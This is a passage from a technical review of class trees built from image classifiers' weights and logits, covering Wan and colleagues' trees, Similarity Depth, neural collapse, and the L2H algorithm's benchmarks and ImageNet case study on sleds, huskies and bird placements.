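Wan and colleagues labeled each node with the lowest common ancestor in WordNet of the classes beneath it. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". This fails for many nodes in the CIFAR-100 tree that group classes by shape or setting. For example, pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water. WordNet groups nouns by the kind of thing they name, not by shape or setting, so a living thing and an artifact, such as a fish and a boat, share only vague ancestors like "whole" and "object".

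These context nodes are the most interesting ones for finding spurious correlations, but someone has to guess what they mean. Wan and colleagues proposed testing the guess with images of classes the network has never seen. They send the images through the node and count how many take the expected branch. The root of one CIFAR-10 tree seemed to separate animals from vehicles, and 80% to 95% of images from unseen animal and vehicle classes in CIFAR-100 took the expected branch.

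They also sent pictures of seashores through a CIFAR-10 tree. It put 88% of them in a group the researchers described as vehicles with a blue context, mostly labeling them ships, although the pictures contained none. This shows that water alone can produce the answer "ship", but it is weaker evidence of a harmful bias because the network had to choose one of ten classes and none was right. Similarly, the tree put 90% of teddy bears among the animals.

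An odd node may also just mean that the network is not very good. The tree from a network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while the tree from a smaller network with 93.64% accuracy grouped airplane, cat and frog together. Kang and Lin's confusion-based trees for two networks with almost the same accuracies as these were nearly identical. A network's weights may therefore be more sensitive to the quality of its training than its mistakes are, though two networks are too few to be sure.

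### Studies with people

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys, all with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, to find out whether the tree helps people judge a model's answers. They compared the tree with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer.

In the first survey, participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified, without seeing the model's answers. Some participants got saliency maps and class probabilities. Others got the path through the tree with its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", but not the last step. The tree group found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses and the saliency group in 87. Random guessing would have found about 200, so the tree helped only a little, and much of the difference between the groups comes from how badly the saliency group did. About 37% of the tree's errors happened at the last step,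 which participants couldn't see.

The second survey used images so blurred that people alone classified only 163 of 600 correctly. With the answers and explanations of both the tree and the original network, they got 255 right. The researchers had chosen the images so that the tree was right in 30% of cases, the original network in another 30% and neither in the rest. Participants sided with the tree in 312 responses and with the original network in only 167, so the tree was more persuasive than the saliency map even though it was right no more often than the network.

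The third survey asked which explanation people would trust when both models gave the same answer. Of the 374 respondents who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree. For images the models got wrong, the figure rose to 73.5%. Wan and colleagues count this as a success for the tree, though trusting an explanation more when the answer is wrong seems like a bad outcome. This result gives anyone using a class tree to look for biases a reason to be wary of paths that merely sound sensible.

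### Searching for ambiguous labels

The tree was more useful for finding pictures with more than one plausible label. If a picture shows two animals, most decisions on its path should be nearly certain, but the one that separates the two animals should be close to even. Wan and colleagues computed the entropy at each node, which is zero when one branch has all the probability and highest when the branches are equally likely. They then ranked images by the difference between the largest and smallest entropies.

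They tried this on ImageNet validation images with models trained on Tiny ImageNet. About half of the top-ranked pictures they show contain two objects, either of which could have been labeled. When they searched instead for images on which the ordinary network was uncertain between two classes, many of the pictures had no visible ambiguity. The evidence is a small set of examples without a count over the whole dataset, but the idea is sensible and could help to identify classes that merge because they appear in the same photographs.

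### Similarity Depth

In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) used the rows of the final layer's weight matrix, which they call class templates, to measure how specific a network's groupings are. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and computed the cosine between every pair of rows. From these they built a graph that keeps only the strongest links needed to connect the classes without forming a loop. In some versions, they first divided the classes into communities and connected each community separately.

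Similarity Depth is the average depth, in WordNet, of the lowest common ancestors of the linked classes:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \mathrm{depth}\big(\mathrm{LCA}(i,j)\big)$$

$E$ is the set of links, and the root of WordNet, "entity", has depth 1. A link between a golden retriever and a garbage truck scores 4, the depth of their lowest common ancestor, "whole". Without communities, the eight networks scored between 7.08 and 7.64. Graphs built from WordNet's own similarity measures scored about 8.5.

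Filus and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned quite specific categories. But the average depth of the links is hard to interpret because some branches of WordNet are much deeper than others. "Golden retriever" is at level 18 and "coral reef" at level 8, so a link between two dogs can score far higher than any link to a reef. At level 7, the retriever's ancestor is only "animal". A single exception also barely changes the average. In a graph with 99 links, replacing one link of depth 8 with one of depth 3 lowers the score by 0.05.

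The individual links are more useful for finding biases. Filus and colleagues marked each link with its depth and examined the pairs of classes joined by shallow links. For each pair, they picked the two training images of one class whose features matched the other class's template best and worst. One network linked "coral reef" to "rock beauty", a reef fish, at depth 3. The worst-matching images were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the network linked the classes because reefs and fish appear together in images. Another network linked "robin" to "stage", perhaps because the backgrounds are similar or because some instruments look like branches. The researchers did not test these explanations by altering the images.

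They also checked whether the networks' mistakes follow the similarities. They built a second graph from the confusion matrix and measured the overlap:

$$\mathrm{SGC} = \frac{|E_s \cap E_t|}{|E_s|}$$

Overlap is the share of the main confusions that the weights would have predicted when the confusion graph is the source $E_s$ and the weight graph is the target $E_t$. When the graphs are swapped, it is the share of close pairs that the network confuses. Overlap tended to be higher in networks with a greater Similarity Depth, most clearly with the weight graph as the source, but eight networks with such similar scores can't establish much of a trend.

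### Neural collapse

A more basic objection to weight-based trees is that long training may erase the differences in distance between classes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified almost every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class moved closer to their average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages moved towards equal lengths and equal angles to each other, and each row of the final layer came to point in the same direction as the average for its class. The researchers called this neural collapse.

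In the limit, every pair of $C$ classes has the same cosine:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For four classes, this cosine is −1/3, and the rows point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For a thousand classes, it is about −0.001, so the cosine distance between any two classes is about 1.001, and a tabby is as far from a lynx as from a garbage truck.

Agglomerative clustering produces a tree even if the closest pair is closer than the next by only a millionth. If the drawing stretches the heights to fill the page, that tree may look as well structured as any other, so it is worth checking how much the cosines vary before interpreting the groups. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the spread of the cosines between rows to track how far collapse has gone.

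Complete collapse is unlikely in most ImageNet models. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 passes on 600 unaltered images per class, about half of what ImageNet offers. Most public models learn from the whole dataset with random crops and other changes, which make the images harder to memorise.

Having too few features can also prevent full collapse. According to *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023), the rows can all be equally far apart only if the number of features is at least the number of classes minus one. For ImageNet-1K, that means at least 999 features. ResNet18 has 512, which is too few, while ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is enough. When the rows can't all be equally far apart, training seems to put similar classes closer together. The researchers trained a ResNet18 with only two features on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, and cats and dogs ended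 up close together in all five trials.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked at whether differences within each class shrink during normal training, which is the first sign of collapse. It found no strong evidence that they do on two image datasets and two text datasets, none of which was ImageNet.

Small residual differences may still be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until the features appeared to collapse. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the features. Those differences were within a label, whereas a class tree depends on differences between labels, so the result only suggests that the residual differences in the rows are more than noise.

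### How much structure survives in ImageNet models

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked the final-layer weight rows of six networks over 400 passes through Mini-ImageNet. The rows of the most similar classes first moved closer together, and their similarity peaked after about 15 passes in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers. They then moved apart, towards right angles, as neural collapse predicts. But this movement levelled off, and the similarity matrices still showed clear blocks of related classes late in training. Most of the remaining mistakes were between classes with similar rows.

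Fully trained ImageNet-1K models also keep a good deal of structure. In *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, Filus and Domańska (2025) compared the rows of the final-layer weights in 42 networks with distances in WordNet and found blocks of related classes in every network. The rank correlation with WordNet was weak (0.08 to 0.38), but WordNet is a poor guide to how artifacts look. It places "lighter" and "remote control" among the closest classes to "ski". In all five of the paper's example networks, the closest class to "ski" was "snowmobile", and in three of them "dogsled" came second. The smaller MobileViT-S also had "chain saw" among its top five, which is harder to explain.

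Bersch and colleagues found that the same broad neighbourhoods, such as birds around "hen" and sea life around "coral reef", appeared in different networks, but the exact order of the neighbours varied. A group of snow-related classes is therefore more trustworthy than the exact merge of a sled with one breed of dog.

They also tested how the neighbourhoods relate to backgrounds. They removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filled the gap with an image-editing model. Six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. Classes with similar rows therefore often share a setting that the networks can recognise without the object.

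In a second experiment, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on backgrounds from the most distant classes than on those from the closest, and the decline remained when they controlled for object size and position. Distances from WordNet gave a different pattern. The distances between rows therefore carry information about how the networks respond to images, including how they use backgrounds.

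The rows still leave out which features occur together in photographs. If fur and snow often appear in the same pictures, a class that depends on fur and one that depends on snow can both score high on those pictures, even with their rows at right angles. For two classes, the covariance of their logits over a set of images, meaning how far they rise and fall together, is

$$\mathrm{cov}(z_i, z_j) = w_i^{T} \, \Sigma \, w_j$$

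where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The weights alone don't contain $\Sigma$, so measuring this effect requires running images through the network, as L2H does.

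## Trees built from logits: the L2H algorithm

L2H (Logits to Hierarchies), an algorithm by Palumbo and colleagues, builds a class tree from each image's runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Correctly classified images also have runners-up, so L2H can use every image, even if the classifier makes too few mistakes to fill a confusion matrix.

Like agglomerative clustering, L2H starts with each class in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step, it picks the group with the lowest confidence score and then finds a partner for it, instead of searching for the closest pair.

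### How a merge works

L2H first applies the ordinary softmax to the logits of every image. It records the class with the highest probability and the probability itself, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer. If $D^c$ is the set of images that the classifier assigned to class $c$, and $g(x)$ is its confidence on image $x$, the score of a group $G$ is

$$s(G) = \sum_{c \in G} \frac{1}{|D^c|} \sum_{x \in D^c} g(x)$$

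This is the sum of the mean confidences of the classes in the group. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so a picture of a husky that the classifier mistakes for a dogsled counts as a dogsled.

The group with the lowest score, $G^*$, merges next. L2H takes the images assigned to the classes in $G^*$ and computes their probabilities again, leaving those classes out:

$$\tilde q_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j \notin G^*} e^{z_j(x)}} \qquad \text{for } k \notin G^*$$

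This is the masked softmax. For the tabby picture in the earlier softmax example, masking "tabby" raises the probability of tiger cat from 0.259 to 0.879 and of lynx from 0.035 to 0.119.

Each image then goes to the class with the highest masked probability, $r(x)$, and adds that probability to the class's total. The tabby picture adds 0.879 to tiger cat and nothing to lynx. For every other group $H$, L2H averages the totals of the classes in the group:

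$$a(H) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{c \in H} \;\; \sum_{x \,:\, r(x) = c} \tilde q_c(x)$$

The inner sum covers only images from $G^*$. L2H merges $G^*$ with the group that has the highest average, then repeats the process until one group is left. It computes the original assignments and confidences only once, so the score of a merged group is the sum of the scores of its two parts.

### An example with four classes

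In an invented example, a classifier has only four classes and assigns ten images to each. Its mean confidence is 0.80 for dogsled, 0.85 for husky, 0.90 for wolf and 0.95 for bobsled. When L2H masks dogsled, the classifier assigns seven of the ten dogsled images to husky with a probability of 0.9 each, and three to bobsled with a probability of 0.7 each. When L2H masks wolf, it assigns nine of the ten wolf images to husky with a probability of 0.9 each, and one to bobsled with a probability of 0.5.

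| Merge | Lowest score | Averages of the other groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dogsled, 0.80 | Husky 7 × 0.9 = 6.3; bobsled 3 × 0.7 = 2.1; wolf 0 | Dogsled joins husky |
| 2 | Wolf, 0.90 | Dogsled and husky (0 + 8.1) / 2 = 4.05; bobsled 0.5 | Wolf joins dogsled and husky |
| 3 | Bobsled, 0.95 | Only one other group is left | Bobsled joins at the root |

After the first merge, the group of dogsled and husky has a score of 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, so wolf has the lowest score and is next.

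In the finished tree, the dogsled is on a branch with two animals, and the other sled is on its own. Sorting the classes by kind of object would have put the two sleds together. The tree groups the dogsled with the animals because of the seven dogsled images that have husky as the runner-up.

### Access and cost

L2H needs only a table of logits with one row per image and one column per class. It doesn't require the classifier's weights, its hidden layers or any retraining. A complete list of probabilities works equally well, because the masked probability is just the ordinary one divided by the share that remains after masking:

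$$\tilde q_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)}{1 - \sum_{j \in G^*} q_j(x)}$$

A service that returns only its top five labels doesn't provide enough information, because later merges mask whole groups of classes, and the best class outside a large group may rank well below fifth. Heavy rounding is also a problem, since the useful differences may be between probabilities such as 0.0004 and 0.0001.

L2H runs on an ordinary processor. Palumbo and colleagues ran it on the logits of all the ImageNet-1K training images in about 28 seconds. This doesn't include the time spent computing the logits with the network. There are about 1.28 billion logits, which take up roughly 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. L2H is fast partly because each merge uses only the images in the group with the lowest score, which is usually small. A group containing a single ImageNet class has about 1,300 images.

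### How the design shapes the tree

Adding up the confidences makes single classes merge first. No class can have a mean confidence above 1, so if every class is above 0.5, any merged group scores higher than any single class. L2H therefore finds a partner for every remaining single class before it picks a merged group. With the mean, the group of dogsled and husky would have scored 0.825, less than wolf's 0.90, so L2H would have looked for a partner for that group next. Palumbo and colleagues chose the sum because it worked well in practice, and they treat the scoring rule as a setting users can change.

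The order of merges therefore does not show how close the classes are. In the example, husky gets a total of 8.1 from wolf images and only 6.3 from dogsled images, yet dogsled merges with husky first because the classifier is less confident about dogsleds. If the mean confidence for wolf had been 0.79 instead of 0.90, wolf would have merged with husky first. Dogsled would then have joined that pair, with an average of 3.15 against 2.1 for bobsled. The tree would have had two animals on the lowest branch and dogsled next to them, even with the same runners-up.

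This matters when a classifier is almost certain about everything, as networks often are on their training images. If most classes have mean confidences above 0.99, differences in the third decimal place can decide which classes merge first. But classes with overlapping labels should merge early because the classifier has trouble separating them. A classifier that divides its probability evenly between "laptop" and "notebook computer" has low confidence in both, and each is the obvious runner-up for the other.

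L2H also measures closeness in only one direction. The ten dogsled images alone determined the first merge. Even if wolf had been the runner-up for all ten husky images, dogsled would still have become husky's closest neighbour. L2H may therefore preserve a one-way link that averaging would hide, such as the one from flatfish to man, but only if the classes merge in the right order.

Suppose that man is the runner-up for ten flatfish pictures and ray for nine, with equal masked probabilities. If flatfish has the lowest confidence of all the classes, it joins man. But if man has a lower confidence and has already joined woman, the ten pictures are averaged over the pair's two classes. That gives five per class, fewer than ray's nine, so flatfish joins ray instead. The strange link between flatfish and man therefore depends on the classifier's confidence about men, which is unrelated to fish.

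The averaging in this example penalises large groups. Without it, a group of a hundred classes would attract many images simply because any of the hundred could be the runner-up. However, averaging also weakens a link to a single member of a large group. If the husky had already been in a group with sixteen other classes, none of which received any wolf images, its 8.1 would have become an average of 0.48. The wolf would then have joined the bobsled, at 0.5, because of one photograph. In a real classifier, other dogs would probably receive some of the wolf images, which would reduce the problem but not necessarily remove it.

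Every class has to join something, even if nothing is close to it. The bobsled joined the other three classes because they were all that was left, so that merge required no bobsled images. The published code returns only a list of the merged pairs, without heights, so a merge based on almost no evidence looks the same as one based on hundreds of images. It would be easy to save the highest and second-highest averages at each step, and a large gap between them would make a surprising merge more credible.

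Masking removes information about how likely a mistake was. Suppose the classifier gives one dogsled picture probabilities of 0.5 for dogsled, 0.4 for husky and 0.1 for everything else, and gives another 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The masked probability of husky is 0.8 for both, so the pictures count equally, even though the classifier came close to calling the first a husky and was never likely to do so with the second. Masking lets L2H get useful data from a very confident classifier, but it also means that two classes can merge without the classifier ever confusing them.

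L2H also loses information about near-ties, because each image counts only towards its best remaining class. If all ten dogsled images had masked probabilities of 0.51 for husky and 0.49 for bobsled, husky would receive 5.1 and bobsled nothing. A run takes less than a minute, so one can repeat it with a different scoring rule or on random halves of the images to check whether a suspicious grouping persists.

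### The clustering experiments

Palumbo and colleagues tested L2H mainly on a different task, sorting unlabelled images into a hierarchy. They used two existing clustering models, TURTLE and TEMI, which divide images into a fixed number of clusters and give each image one logit per cluster. L2H then arranged the clusters into a tree. The researchers set the number of clusters to the true number of classes, built the tree from the training images and scored it on the test images.

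They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes, and compared L2H with several methods that build a hierarchy directly:

- **TreeVAE** trains a network to reproduce images and grows a tree inside it, with a separate image-producing part for each leaf.
- **DeepECT** compresses the images and repeatedly splits the compressed data in two.
- **HypHC** arranges the data in a curved space in which trees fit naturally. It worked with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to text.
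- **Agglomerative clustering** merged individual images, each reduced to 50 numbers.

L2H outperformed the specialised deep models and was much faster. Having many classes hindered those models but not L2H. The training times in the table are in minutes, averaged over three runs, and include the time for training TURTLE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
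| L2H with TURTLE | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepECT | 24.1 | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| HypHC | 163.7 | 153.3 | 195.3 |
| TreeVAE | 364.1 | 756.3 | 2,293.7 |

On Food-101, TreeVAE took over 38 hours. The comparison of quality is less fair than the comparison of speed. The researchers gave TreeVAE only 20 clusters for CIFAR-100 and Food-101 because it needed so much time and memory, so it couldn't have separated all the classes. DeepECT failed to grow a useful tree on colour images.

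### Dendrogram purity and least hierarchical distance

The main score in these experiments, dendrogram purity, measures how well a tree keeps images of the same class together. Kobren, Monath and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Hierarchical Algorithm for Extreme Clustering*, describe it as the average result of a random procedure. Pick two images of the same true class, find their lowest common ancestor in the tree, and calculate what fraction of all the images beneath that node belong to the class. In symbols,

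$$\mathrm{DP} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,y) \in P} \frac{|L(x,y) \cap C(x)|}{|L(x,y)|}$$

where $P$ is the set of all pairs of images with the same true class, $L(x,y)$ is the set of images beneath the lowest common ancestor of $x$ and $y$, and $C(x)$ is the set of images of their class. If both images are in the same leaf, that leaf is their lowest common ancestor.

Most pairs are in the same leaf if the clusters are accurate, so dendrogram purity depends heavily on the quality of the leaves. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a second score, least hierarchical distance, which uses only the pairs that ended up in different leaves:

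$$\mathrm{LHD} = \frac{1}{|\bar P|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \bar P} \frac{\log_2 t(x,y) - 1}{\log_2 K - 1}$$

$\bar P$ is the set of those separated pairs, $t(x,y)$ is the number of branches on the path between the leaves for $x$ and $y$, and $K$ is the number of leaves. Lower scores are better. Two leaves that share a parent are two branches apart and score 0, while the longest possible path in a tree with two-way splits has $K$ branches and scores 1.

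### How much of the result is due to L2H

*Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check on the benchmark. Its method, DeepTaxonNet, trains a network together with a tree of 2,047 nodes. The paper tests the method first on the images themselves and then on features from DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels. All figures in the table are percentages.

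| Method | Input | CIFAR-10 purity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 purity | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepECT | Images | 10.0 | 10.3 | – | – |
| TreeVAE | Images | 35.3 | 53.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| DeepTaxonNet | Images | 42.9 | 68.0 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| DeepTaxonNet | DINOv2 features | 88.0 | 99.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 |
| L2H with TEMI | CLIP features | 90.2 | 95.6 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| L2H with TURTLE | CLIP and DINOv2 features | 98.8 | 99.5 | 80.3 | 89.6 |

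"Purity" is dendrogram purity. For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues gave TreeVAE a full 100 leaves, and it still reached an accuracy of only 12.0%.

With better features, DeepTaxonNet's purity more than doubled on CIFAR-10 and rose from 8.3% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100. The pre-trained features that TURTLE and TEMI use therefore probably explain much of the gap between L2H and the older methods. L2H with TURTLE still has the highest purity, but DeepTaxonNet's numbers aren't strictly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a modified version of dendrogram purity and relied on the training images' labels to decide which classes each node represents.

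The accuracy columns also don't measure how well L2H works. L2H uses the clusters it receives as leaves and only decides how to arrange them, so the 99.5% accuracy comes entirely from TURTLE.

### Why a high score doesn't validate the tree

A tree can have perfect dendrogram purity even if its upper branches make no sense. According to *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), purity equals 1 exactly when every class has a branch containing all of its images and no others. If a classifier makes no mistakes, every leaf is already such a branch, so shuffling the thousand ImageNet classes at random over the leaves would still give a purity of 1. Kobren and colleagues prove that, if the classes are well separated, their algorithm can rearrange branches to make a tree more balanced while keeping a purity of 1.

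The high score on CIFAR-10 is largely a result of this. If the errors are spread evenly, an accuracy of 99.5% means that about 99% of same-class pairs share the correct leaf. Any arrangement of the ten clusters would then score between about 98.6% and 99.0%, so the reported 98.8% is little evidence of a good arrangement. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a range of about 72% to 82%, so the arrangement matters more. The reported 80.3% is near the top of that range, which suggests that L2H put clusters whose images get mixed up with each other close together, although the real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

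*Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors* (2020) argues that dendrogram purity is best suited to trees meant to produce a single flat set of clusters, and recommends scores that take the whole tree into account. A theorem in *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) shows that perfect separation of three or more classes doesn't guarantee that the distances between them contain any information about a hierarchy. Neural collapse is an extreme case of this problem.

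When a classifier makes mistakes, both scores are better for a tree that puts the confused classes close together. Suppose the four-class example has ten true images of each class, and the classifier gets everything right except for one husky, which it calls a dogsled. In the L2H tree, the lowest node containing that husky and the other nine is the one for dogsled and husky, where half of the 20 images are huskies. In a tree that separates the sleds from the animals, the lowest such node is the root, where a quarter of the 40 images are huskies. The L2H tree has a purity of 0.952 and the other tree 0.940. The single mistake makes a much larger difference to least hierarchical distance, which is 0 for the L2H tree and 1 for the other.

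The tree with a sled beside a dog scores better on both measures, but the scores don't show whether the classifier is biased. They would be the same whether the classifier calls any dog on snow a dogsled, which would be a bias, or the husky was actually standing in front of a sled.

The CIFAR-100 tree that Palumbo and colleagues built with TURTLE is similarly ambiguous. It groups whales and dolphins with fish, but puts otters, beavers and seals with small and medium-sized land mammals. The researchers attribute this to body shape, since whales and dolphins are streamlined like fish, while the other three have limbs and fur. That is plausible, but whales, dolphins and fish also tend to appear against open water, and the benchmark scores would be just as high if the model had grouped them by background.

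## The ImageNet case study

Palumbo and colleagues designed L2H to sort unlabelled images, but they also tried it on an ordinary classifier with the thousand ImageNet classes. They chose InternImage, a convolutional network from 2022 whose filters adjust their sampling points to each image. They gave its logits to L2H, drew the resulting tree as a circle with the classes around the edge, and looked for classes in unexpected places.

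The researchers coloured the leaves according to WordNet and judged the tree by eye. The case study has no scores like those in the clustering experiments.

### Artifacts, organisms and birds

The first colouring marked each class as an artifact or an organism, and the two colours mostly fell in different parts of the circle. Alsallakh and colleagues had found the same split in classifiers' errors. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) found a similar one in Inception-v1, an older network, by measuring how closely the network's loss (the penalty that training minimises) on one picture correlates with its loss on another. Among 10,000 random validation images, animals separated from things, with fruit and vegetables in between. The broad split therefore seems to be common in ImageNet classifiers and not a product of L2H.

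The InternImage tree grouped birds well, given that it was built from labels with no hierarchy. A single branch contained 58 of the 60 bird classes that the researchers counted. One half of the branch held nearly all the aquatic birds, along with separate clusters of parrots and birds of prey. The other half held clusters of passerines (perching birds such as finches) and game birds.

Parrots and birds of prey aren't aquatic, though, and the researchers don't discuss why they are in the same half as aquatic birds. The reason may be trivial, since the last merges in L2H average over many classes and can depend on very little evidence. The researchers also don't say which two bird classes are missing from the branch. If either was placed among the artifacts, it might be more interesting than the 58 in the expected branch.

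The choice of colours affects which outliers a reader notices. When artifacts and organisms have different colours, a sled among animals stands out, but a trombone among kitchen tools would not, because they are all artifacts. The researchers made two more versions of the drawing, one marking birds, dogs and clothing and the other marking birds, mammals and reptiles, but neither would reveal the trombone. They also give examples of outliers without reporting how many there are, so it is hard to tell how unusual any of them is.

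The paper discusses three cases in its text. One may be a bias in the model, one has no known explanation, and one is probably a fault in WordNet.

### Sleds and sled dogs

Palumbo and colleagues noticed a small group of snow-related artifacts, including dogsled, snowmobile and bobsled, inside a large branch of organisms in the tree. This group merged with Arctic animals such as malamute, Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The researchers inferred that the merge reflects an "intuitive correlation between classes" and points to "potential biases" in the model, but they report no experiment on its cause.

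The branch groups the vehicles with each other, the dogs with each other, and the vehicles with the dogs. These three groupings may have different causes, so the table covers the four usual reasons for each one. The entries are judgments based on what the classes are, not measurements.

| Reason | Vehicles together | Dogs together | Vehicles with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Partly, since dogsleds and bobsleds are both sleds | Yes | No |
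| Same photographs | Rarely | Possibly | Yes, for dogsleds |
| Shared setting | Yes, snow and ice | Possibly | Possibly |
| Overlapping labels | No | Yes, since ImageNet's full name for one class is "Eskimo dog, husky" | No |

Only the last column is surprising, and the simplest explanation is that photographs of dogsleds usually have dogs in them. The breeds in that column are also used to pull sleds. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *dog sledding* article, the Inuit developed the Eskimo dog to haul heavy loads over hard-packed snow, and breeders crossed malamutes with larger southern dogs to get freighting dogs. Siberian huskies are sled dogs too. When huskies are pulling the sled, "Siberian husky" correctly describes the picture even though the official label is "dogsled". A classifier that ranks "Siberian husky" second has therefore made no mistake, but ranking it second is enough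 for L2H to merge the classes.

This explanation seems to leave out the snowmobile and the bobsled, which don't need dogs. But L2H merges whole groups, so one member can determine where the others go. Suppose that the three vehicles have already merged and L2H is looking for a partner for them. The classifier has assigned 1,300 images to each, or 3,900 in all. With the vehicles masked, these invented images go to the following classes:

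| Images | Best remaining class | Masked probability | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all dogsleds) | One of three sled dogs | 0.8 | 800 / 3 = 267 |
| 1,500 | One of ten other vehicles | 0.6 | 900 / 10 = 90 |
| 1,400 | Scattered over many other groups | Various | Below 90 |

The vehicles join the dogs in the tree by a wide margin, but the classifier's second choice for a snowmobile or bobsled picture is never a dog. The snowmobile's place near the huskies is therefore weak evidence that the classifier associates the two.

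It also matters which group's images produced the merge. If it was the images assigned to the vehicles, the obvious cause is the dogs in the dogsled photographs. The merge would be more suspicious if it came from the images assigned to the dogs, because many photographs of huskies presumably show no sled, and one would expect the runner-up to be another breed. Even then, averaging would give the small group of vehicles an advantage over a large group of other dogs. The circular drawing doesn't show the direction of the merge, but the published code stores each merge as an ordered pair whose first element is the group that supplied the images.

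### The case for snow

The other explanation is that InternImage responds to the snow itself. Snow probably helps explain why the vehicles are together, just as it may explain why "ski" and "snowmobile" were so close in Filus and Domańska's networks. The choice of animals is a clue to whether snow also explains the merge with the dogs. All three that Palumbo and colleagues name are sled dogs, while ImageNet also has classes for the ice bear and the Arctic fox, which live on snow but don't pull sleds. If those two were as close to the snowmobile as the huskies are, snow would be the more likely link.

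At least one other model depends on snow. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) sorted photographs of ice bears by background and tested a version of CLIP on them. CLIP's accuracy was 97.62% for bears on snow and 70.91% for bears on grass. This makes a snow cue in InternImage plausible, but the two models learned differently. Also, a model that struggles to recognise bears on grass doesn't necessarily confuse bears with other things found on snow.

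*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) has a well-known example about huskies and snow, which may make the snow explanation seem more plausible than the evidence warrants. To see whether people could detect a bad classifier, the researchers deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 other pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Before seeing explanations of its answers, 10 of 27 participants trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people notice a bias, but not that classifiers trained on all of ImageNet have this one.

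For artifacts such as sleds, spurious correlations are common enough to take seriously. Peychev and colleagues attributed up to 15% of the best models' errors on artifacts to them, the second-largest source they identified. The share was much smaller for organisms. For artifacts, it rose as models became more accurate, presumably because better models make fewer other mistakes. But Peychev and colleagues counted an error as spurious only if the predicted object was missing from the picture. By that standard, "dogsled" for a husky standing alone in the snow would be an error, but a second-place "husky" for a dogsled with its team would not.

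On the present evidence, dogs in the dogsled photographs are the better explanation for the merge, because they would be enough to produce it even if the classifier ignored snow. The classifier may still have a snow bias, but testing for one would require changing the pictures or at least sorting them by background.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) did alter pictures of dogs from this branch, though to test a different network and cue. It examined how the model ResNet50 Robust chooses between Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute. The researchers suspected that people in the picture affected the choice, so they pasted a person into the lower right corner of sixty images that the model had classified as huskies. The average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265, which was also the new average for malamute. Because a person isn't part of either breed, this is a clearer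 sign of a spurious correlation than anything known about the sleds. As with the maples and oaks, a class tree would not have drawn attention to the problem.

### The peacock among the parrots

The second outlier is a peacock in the cluster of parrots. Peacocks belong to the pheasant family, so one would expect them to be with the game birds. Palumbo and colleagues call the placement a potential outlier but don't try to explain it.

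Colour is one possibility, since macaws and lorikeets, two of the parrots in ImageNet, have bright feathers that often include blue or green. Most peacocks are blue, so this would be a real similarity between the birds and not a spurious correlation, although a classifier that relied on colour alone might fail on a white peacock. Peacocks and parrots may also share a setting, since people photograph both in zoos and parks.

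The placement may also come from L2H's averaging, which penalises large groups. The peacock could join a small group of parrots even if more of its pictures had a game bird as the runner-up. Until someone checks the real totals, there is little reason to believe the placement reveals anything about InternImage.

### The bustard among the game birds

Bustards are large birds that live on the ground in dry, open country. WordNet classifies them as wading birds, and therefore as aquatic birds, but the InternImage tree puts them with the game birds. Palumbo and colleagues favor the model's grouping, because common definitions describe bustards as terrestrial game birds.

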